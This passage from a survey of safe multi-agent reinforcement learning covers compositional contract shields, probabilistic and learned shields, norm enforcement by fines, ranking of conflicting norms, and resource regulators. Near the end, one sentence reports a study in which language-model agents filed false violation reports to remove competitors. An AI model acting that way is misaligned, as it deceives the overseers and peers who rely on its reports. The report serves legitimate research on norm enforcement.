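Ordering the guarantees works for the platoon, but some teams need promises in both directions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) lets agents rely on each other by checking all their promises together. A contract contains one promise for each agent, and together the promises must imply the team's safety rule.

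To check a contract, the method adds a record of each promise to the state and runs the same shrinking computation as before. A state stays in the region only if each agent can be given a list of actions such that no combination of actions from these lists breaks a promise or leads out of the region. If the starting state remains, the method certifies the contract and uses the lists as the agents' shields. Circular promises are safe here because the computation proves that the agents can keep all of them at once.

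Requiring lists does not make the safe region smaller than under a central shield enforcing the same promises, because a single joint action is already a product subset. It does leave fewer actions to choose from within the region. Each agent must also be able to work out its own list from the contract and its past observations. Otherwise the guarantee holds in theory, but the agents cannot apply it without communicating.

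Adalat and colleagues illustrate the idea with the same three permitted joint actions as at the bridge. A shield that permits an action only if it is safe against everything the other agent might do would force both vehicles to wait. If either vehicle promises always to wait, the other may go. The choice between these two contracts can depend on reward, whereas the choice in the earlier splitting algorithm is arbitrary.

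In Pressure Plate, one of the six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a runner crosses to a goal. Until it reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back through any door it has gone through. Without promises, it can't go through any door, because the agent on the plate might leave. If both holders promise to stay until the runner reaches the goal, the runner's shield can let it through.

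The designer prepares a set of certified contracts before training. During training, the agents try each contract for a block of five or ten episodes and then favour contracts with high recent returns. In most environments, they also give a bonus to contracts they have tried less often. They switch contracts only between episodes, so the full guarantee of one contract holds throughout each episode. They have to agree on these switches and share their returns, but do not communicate within an episode.

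Adalat and colleagues prove that this approach can recover the optimal safe value if some certified contract permits an optimal safe policy that is deterministic. A deterministic optimal safe policy always exists for a team that shares one reward and sees the full state, as the earlier argument about hard norms and the duality gap showed. The theorem does not guarantee that the search will find the right contract or that the agents will learn the policy.

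The number of possible contracts grows quickly with the number of agents. With ten possible promises for each of six agents, there are a million combinations, and checking each one requires a model of the whole team. The search certified 22 of 12,001 combinations for a platoon and 390 of 4,097 in a foraging task. All six environments had only two or three controlled agents. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, excluding the time needed to prepare the contracts.

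The ordinary method could not produce separate shields for the chosen safety rule in three environments, including Pressure Plate. In the other three, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with ordinary separate shields and came close to the reward of a centrally controlled team with a shield. Adalat and colleagues ran each setting three times and reported the rewards only as curves.

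### Chance and learned models

A shield that must exclude every violation can become too strict if rare failures are possible. Suppose the vehicle near the barrier fails to brake 1% of the time. Repeated failures could then cause a collision from any distance. The computation therefore removes every state in which the vehicle is moving, and the shield forces it to stand still forever.

The actual risk may be tiny. With three free cells and speed 1, a vehicle that brakes at every step hits the barrier only if braking fails three times in a row, which has a one-in-a-million chance. A designer could replace the hard norm with a limit on the probability of a violation and permit any action whose risk stays below it. But the risks add up over time. If the vehicle took the same risk 100,000 times, the chance of at least one collision would be about 10%.

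Probabilistic logic shields, which Yang, Marra and colleagues introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), use no threshold. They multiply the probability of each action by the estimated probability that the action is safe, and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) P(safe | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) P(safe | s, b).

Suppose each vehicle at the bridge independently goes half the time. The crossing is safe with probability 0.2 if both go, and always safe otherwise. Applying the formula to joint actions lowers the probability that both go from 25% to 6.25%, and the probability of an accident from 20% to 5%. The vehicles' actions are then correlated, so this version needs a central component or a shared signal.

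If each vehicle applies the formula to its own actions and treats the other's original policy as fixed, each goes with probability 0.375. Both then go 14% of the time, and the probability of an accident is about 11%. If an accident were certain whenever both went, each vehicle would still go one time in three, and they would collide in one encounter out of nine, whereas the central version would rule out collisions. Separate probabilistic shields therefore do not become a hard norm even when the modelled risk of a joint action reaches 100%.

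The main weakness of shields that do give a hard guarantee is that the model may be incorrect. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their models with subtle but serious errors before they had accurate ones. For example, if a model assumes that every move succeeds, the computation may prove that a robot can safely enter a cell that another robot is about to leave, even though something could block the other robot's way.

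Other methods learn what is safe from experience. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis show in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* how to learn shields without a model or safety rule from the designer, for teams that see the full state. Melcer explains in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* that shields can prevent all violations when a model is available, but that without one the aim is only to make the agents as safe as possible.

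Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, learn the policy together with an approximation of the safe region, the set of states from which the team can keep satisfying its constraints forever. The agents can therefore learn to avoid dead ends as well as immediate violations. In the exact version of the method, the estimate converges to a Nash equilibrium, where no single agent can improve the team's safety by changing its own policy. The method can therefore miss states that would be safe if several agents changed their policies together. The practical version uses neural networks and reduced violations in tests, but an approximate region does not give the guarantee that a computed one does.

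### What agents learn under a shield

A shield can act before or after an agent chooses an action. Koenighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the first pre-shielding and the second post-shielding. Pre-shielding works like an action mask, so agents choose only among safe actions. Under post-shielding, an agent can propose any action, and the shield replaces unsafe ones.

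When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the agent could learn from either its own proposal or the replacement. If it credits the result to its unsafe proposal, it learns that the proposal was as good as the safe replacement. This does no harm while the shield is working, but the agent will have no reason to avoid the unsafe action if someone later removes the shield.

Melcer and colleagues therefore let their agents learn twice from each correction. An agent learns first from the safe action and the reward it brought, then from its original proposal as if that had led to the same result, but with 10 subtracted from the reward. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues likewise penalize every agent whose action the central shield changes. These are soft penalties on proposals, and the hard norm still holds however small the penalties are.

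The penalties and the correction rule can still influence which safe behaviour the agents learn. Suppose each vehicle at the bridge wants to cross, and a central shield stops vehicle 2 whenever both propose to go. Vehicle 1 then always does best by going. If the shield also penalizes vehicle 2 for each correction, vehicle 2 learns to wait. The prohibition alone left two equilibria, and the correction rule selects one of them.

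If the shield instead stops one of the two at random and punishes neither, both vehicles do best by always proposing to go, and each crosses half the time. A punishment greater than the value of a crossing prevents this fair outcome, because a vehicle that expects the other to go would rather wait. The vehicles then again have to settle who yields. No collision occurs in any of these cases, but the division of crossings changes.

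The experiments don't suggest that shields generally prevent learning. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' agents earned more reward with the central shield than without it on three of four maps, possibly because unsafe actions had made learning less stable. In Yang and Yoshida's small tests with two agents, adding their less restrictive shield after training worked about as well as using it throughout. The agents reached their targets most often with these two methods, and never collided while the shield was active. Using the shield from the beginning also prevents collisions during training, which matters if the agents are real machines.

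A shield may also help because it has information that the agents lack. In Melcer and colleagues' tests with momentum, some agents saw only their relative positions and had no memory, but their shields could compute the current momentum from earlier positions. With random starting positions, agents without shields averaged 116 violations in 100 test episodes and had a return of 33. With separate shields, they had no violations and a return of 81. When all the agents could observe momentum directly, the returns were almost equal: 94 without shields and 95 with them.

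## Norms that say what to do after a violation

A shield prevents violations by keeping agents out of dead ends. It cannot guide agents that are already in one, because none of their actions is safe. Yet many ordinary rules apply only after another rule has been broken. For example, an insurer that breaches its solvency requirement must inform its supervisor.

### Preventing violations and responding to them

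Researchers in normative multi-agent systems distinguish regimentation, which makes violations impossible, from enforcement, which leaves them possible and responds to them, usually with a sanction. *Centralized norm enforcement in mixed-motive multiagent reinforcement learning* (Cheang, Brandão and Sichman, 2022) traces this distinction to a 1994 paper by Jones and Sergot. Hard norms are regimented, and soft penalties are one form of enforcement.

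Regimentation has the advantage that nobody needs to catch offenders. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), enforcement begins only after somebody detects a violation, but the paper also notes that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. *Governing Governance* (2017) points out that to regiment a norm, the designer must be able to program the agent directly or build a physical barrier. A barrier against speeding would also stop a driver who has to speed in an emergency. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) adds that regimentation reduces the agents' autonomy.

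Sanctions may need enforcement too. In an example from *Governing Governance*, a passenger who boards a train without a ticket must pay a fine, and a guard should remove a passenger who refuses to pay. Both rules apply only after the passenger has broken an earlier one.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that the right response also depends on why an agent broke the norm. The authorities should fine a driverless taxi that speeds to save time, but waive the fine if it speeds because a passenger needs urgent medical care. A platform should sanction activists who openly break a content rule to change it, but also record their protest as a sign that the rule may need reform. An owner whose car always speeds to show off wealth should be fined and have no influence on reform.

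Regimentation would prevent all four violations, including the emergency trip and the protest. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that regimentation is especially tempting in digital systems, where blocking an action is easy. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test their proposal on a working system.

### What a feasibility set leaves out

In the norm "do not enter the room; if you enter, leave at once", the second half is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only after a violation of another norm. A designer could try to express both halves in the feasibility set F by permitting only "stay out" for a robot outside the room and only "leave" for a robot inside it.

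If the robot starts outside and can always stay there, it never enters, so the second half never applies. The designer could delete it without changing what any permitted policy does.

Suppose the robot is in a corridor where its only available action is to enter the room. F(s) is then empty, so no policy can satisfy the hard-norm condition. The robot fails the condition whether it leaves at once or stays inside for an hour, so F does not distinguish between the two behaviours, although the second half of the norm requires the first.

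The designer could permit entry from this corridor, so that the robot may enter but must then leave. But the corridor would no longer be a dead end, and a robot with a choice of routes would have no reason to avoid it. To make the robot avoid the room where possible and leave quickly otherwise, the designer has to rank violations. F cannot represent a ranking because every state-action pair is either in F or not.

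Conflicting norms cause the same problem. Suppose two robots are inside the room and the exit is wide enough for only one. One norm requires both robots to leave at once, and another forbids collisions.

| Joint action | Collisions | Robots that fail to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Both try to leave | 1 | 0 |
| One leaves, one waits | 0 | 1 |
| Both wait | 0 | 2 |

Every joint action breaks a norm, so F(s) is empty. Choosing the joint action with the fewest violations rules out both robots waiting, but leaves a tie between a collision and a short delay. If the norm against collisions has priority, one robot should leave while the other waits. As at the bridge, someone still has to decide which robot goes first.

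### A supervisor that permits the lesser evil

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a supervisor that filters an agent's actions. At each step, the supervisor translates the state and the norms into logical rules, and a theorem prover determines which actions are forbidden. The rules can have exceptions, such as a permission to turn right at a red light that overrides the general ban on proceeding.

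The agent then chooses the best of the remaining actions. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the norm system it violates and permits only those with the lowest score. In the corridor, the supervisor would let the robot enter because there is no alternative, and the robot would then have to leave.

Neufeld tested the supervisor on a small version of Pac-Man with one ghost that moved at random. Eating the ghost earned extra points, but the norms forbade it. In some versions, the agent also received penalties during training for actions that the theorem prover found forbidden. The table shows the results of 1,000 test games after 9,000 training games.

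| Penalties in training | Supervisor in test games | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| No | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

The supervisor alone stopped the agent from eating ghosts but made it much worse at the game, because the agent had learned to play without the restriction. Neufeld compares this to a car that gets no warning that a road is private until it arrives there and has to turn back. Penalties during training let the agent plan a permitted route from the start but did not prevent every violation. Combining the supervisor with penalties worked best, leaving one violation, which occurred when the agent ran into the ghost just as it ate the pellet that makes ghosts edible.

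Neufeld also proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies have the fewest violations, because doubling the penalty doubles every policy's total. But a penalty can still be too small when the agent adds it to the reward. The agent needs either a sufficient weight on the penalty or a rule that compares violations before rewards. Both methods led to the same policy in this test.

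The training penalties cannot handle contrary-to-duty obligations well. Suppose an agent must do *a* or, failing that, *b*. Since it can take only one action at a time, the theorem prover infers from the duty to do *a* that *b* and every other alternative are forbidden. The agent therefore receives the same penalty for *b* as for an action that fulfills neither duty.

When two norms conflict and one overrides the other, an agent that obeys the stronger norm receives no penalty for breaking the weaker one. Neufeld thinks this is right for a parent who speeds to take a dying child to hospital, but not necessarily for an agent whose own earlier choices caused the conflict.

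### Fines for breaking temporal norms

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives each norm its own fine. It adapts the restraining bolt, a technique from De Giacomo and colleagues. The designer describes a type of behaviour in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. A small automaton follows the agent's run and detects when the description becomes true. The automaton's current state is added to the agent's state, as the remaining budget was in earlier examples, so the reward can depend on past events.

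The original technique rewards the agent when a description holds. This can backfire if the description is "the agent obeys the norm", because an agent also obeys a conditional norm whenever the condition does not arise, so it can collect rewards by wasting time.

Neufeld and colleagues show this with a merchant who gathers wood and ore, and must not take wood from trees. Each item brings 50 points when collected and 100 when sold. The merchant would sell the wood six steps later, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the reward r for each step of compliance must satisfy

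r > 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 103.1

to make the merchant leave the tree alone. But the merchant could also stay in an area with bandits and no trees, and collect the compliance reward there for longer. To prevent this, r must be below 60.0. No reward meets both requirements.

Fines avoid this problem, because an agent gains nothing from staying in a place where the norm does not apply. In the same example, any fine above 103.1 makes the merchant leave the tree alone, sell the ore and finish the journey.

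In a larger test, the merchant had to avoid dangerous areas and, if attacked in one, give up its goods instead of fighting. Neufeld and colleagues set the fines by trial and error, at 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to give up the goods. They forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market, so it had to pass through the first dangerous area. It gave up its goods there and then avoided the second, although the route through it offered more resources.

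This result depends on resetting the automaton after each violation. Without the reset, the merchant would have received the same fine whether or not it entered the second area, so it would have had no reason to avoid that area. The method handles exceptions by refunding the fine. When the merchant was fined 100 for taking wood and refunded 100 if it had none, it took wood exactly once.

### Norms that come before reward

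Setting fines by hand is difficult when norms conflict, because each fine must be large enough relative to both the reward and the other fines. Lexicographic priority lets the designer rank the norms instead. The designer first keeps only the policies with the fewest expected violations of the most important norm, then repeats this for each remaining norm in order of importance. If several policies tie on every norm, the designer chooses the one with the highest reward.

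A third option, besides hard norms and fixed penalties, is to rank joint policies first by their expected number of violations and then by reward. If some policy can obey the norm with certainty, the smallest expected number of violations is zero, so the ranking keeps the same policies as a hard norm. If no policy can, a hard norm leaves no candidates, while the ranking keeps the policies with the fewest expected violations. Unlike with a fixed penalty, no amount of reward can make up for an additional expected violation.

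Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) add such a ranking to restraining bolts in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. They use multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), with each norm and the original reward as separate objectives. They prove that a policy that satisfies the ranking always exists, and that with suitable fines every optimal policy satisfies it. The method uses discounting, so later violations count for less. As with the earlier penalty thresholds, the guarantee covers only optimal policies.

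For a single norm, the general test for penalties shows how large the fine must be. With several norms, the method finds the fines in three steps:

1. It computes the expected reward and violations of all the policies that are optimal under some combination of fines.
2. It picks the policy that satisfies the designer's ranking.
3. It uses a linear programme to find the smallest total of fines that makes this policy better than the others by a fixed margin.

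In one test, one norm required the merchant to reach the market before sunset, and a lower-priority norm banned it from dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through one such area. With only the ban in force, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both norms, it went through that area, avoided a second one and reached the market on time.

The computed fines were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the less important norm had the larger fine. This is probably because the merchant already earned points for reaching the market, whereas the second dangerous area offered extra resources that the fine had to outweigh. The size of a fine therefore shows how much the agent needs on top of its other incentives, not how important the norm is.

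The method also found that fines of 2.9 and 67.7 were enough for the earlier norms about dangerous areas and attacks, compared with 5 and 120 set by hand. In a third test, permission to take wood took effect after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and then obeyed the ban again. Because the agent learns a separate estimate for each norm, the designer can switch norms on and off without retraining it.

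The main drawback is the amount of computation, since the number of policies in the first step can grow exponentially with the number of states. Even for the two norms about the deadline and dangerous areas, finding the fines took about two and a half hours.

### When a strict ranking is too strict

A strict ranking of norms can lead to absurd results if there is always some risk of violating an important norm. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) give the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. The car never leaves the garage because every trip risks a collision, while staying parked may not.

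Suppose each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, and another norm requires the car to take patients to hospital. Under the ranking, the car stays parked however many patients need it. With fines, it makes the trip unless the fine for a collision is at least a million times the fine for leaving a patient behind. Fines therefore let the designer treat collisions as much worse than other violations without making every other duty irrelevant.

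Neufeld and colleagues loosen the ranking by giving each policy a score. The score is a weighted sum of the policy's average reward, as a share of the maximum, and the share of possible violations it avoids for each norm. Each rank has b times the weight of the rank below. With b = 10, avoiding one more percentage point of the possible violations of a norm raises the score as much as avoiding ten more points for a norm one rank lower. As b grows, the score approaches a strict ranking.

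They then search for fines that lead to a high score, because computing the fines exactly would take too long in larger environments. Each search tried 100 combinations of fines and trained five policies per combination. Searching makes the method practical for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, but the exact method's guarantee no longer applies.

The experiments used a larger Pac-Man maze with two ghosts. One norm forbade eating ghosts, but a conflicting norm with higher priority required the agent to eat one before its score reached 100. The best compromise was therefore to eat exactly one ghost early. In some tests, the agent also had to stop for a turn after eating a ghost, which is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The table compares two standard learning methods, PPO and DQN.

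| Norms | Method | Games without a ghost eaten in time | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 72.7% | 3.64 | 85.2% |
| None | DQN | 64.7% | 3.71 | 84.2% |
| Eat no ghosts | PPO | not required | 0.005 | 89.2% |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | not required | 0.009 | 93.1% |
| Both conflicting norms | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 81.7% |
| Both conflicting norms | DQN | 40.6% | 0.09 | 18.1% |
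| Both, plus stopping | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90.0% |
| Both, plus stopping | DQN | 11.9% | 0.86 | 77.4% |

PPO came close to the compromise. DQN often failed to eat a ghost in time, possibly in part because the researchers had used PPO to choose the fines for the conflicting norms. Both methods learned to stop after eating a ghost. PPO failed to stop about three times in 1,000 games, and DQN never failed.

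In a version that permitted eating one of the two ghosts, raising b slightly improved compliance with the more important norm but caused many more violations of the other.

Agents that learned from images could follow simple norms but not the conflicting ones. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this failure to the long delay between an agent's choices and the resulting penalty for not eating a ghost.

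### More than one learner

The supervisor, merchant and Pac-Man experiments each have only one learner. The bandits and ghosts are part of its environment, so the results do not show how several agents would respond to the same fines.

The exact method should extend to a team that shares one reward, sees the full state and knows what each automaton has recorded. As with hard norms, each member could carry out its own part of a deterministic optimal joint policy. The large number of joint actions would make the computation even harder.

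If agents have separate interests, a ranking can eliminate a mixed equilibrium that a finite fine leaves in place. Suppose each vehicle at the one-lane bridge first minimises the probability of a collision and only then tries to cross as often as possible. It waits if the other vehicle has any chance of going, and goes if the other is certain to wait. The only equilibria are therefore the two in which exactly one vehicle goes. But identical vehicles with the same policy would both wait forever, as under a hard norm.

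Cheang and colleagues studied several learners in a different setting, where a regulator learned both the norm and the fine. Five participants repeatedly took units from a shared resource that regrew over time. The resource grew fastest when the stock was at half its maximum, adding 3,750 units per round, or 750 for each participant. Each participant could take up to 1,500 units, so together they could easily exhaust the stock.

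At the start of each period, the regulator set a consumption limit l and a fine multiplier λ. A participant that took c units, with c above l, paid a fine of (c − l)(λ + 1). It therefore kept

c − (c − l)(λ + 1) = l − λ(c − l).

If λ is zero, the fine removes exactly the excess, so the participant gains nothing by breaking the limit. Any positive λ makes the violation a loss. For example, with a limit of 750 and λ = 1, a participant that takes 1,500 units keeps none. The right limit is harder to find than the right fine, which is easy to set here because the gain from exceeding the limit is proportional to the excess and does not depend on what the others do.

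Without the regulator, the participants quickly used up the resource in every episode. With it, they did the same at first, but around episode 500 the regulator began to lower the limit, and total consumption rose. By the end of training, consumption was fairly close to the benchmark of 750,000 units per episode, which assumes maximum growth in all 200 rounds.

The study is an early demonstration. All five participants shared one policy, and the environment detected every violation. Cheang and colleagues compared the regulator only with having no regulator. A cap that blocked consumption above the same limit might have worked equally well, so the results do not show that fines work better than hard norms. Like traffic laws, equal individual limits also rule out some harmless combinations, such as one participant taking 1,500 units while another takes none.

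Later work examines parts of this problem separately. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies a planner that learns to allocate shared resources in a network but does not learn norms or fines. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, designed penalties for language-model agents that report one another's violations, and found that some agents file false reports to remove competitors.

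The timing of fines can also matter. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare fines that apply when resources are abundant with fines that apply when they are scarce. Fines during abundance can lead to full cooperation and keep resources plentiful. Fines during scarcity may prevent complete collapse, but they often leave the environment in a very poor state or cycling between better and worse conditions.
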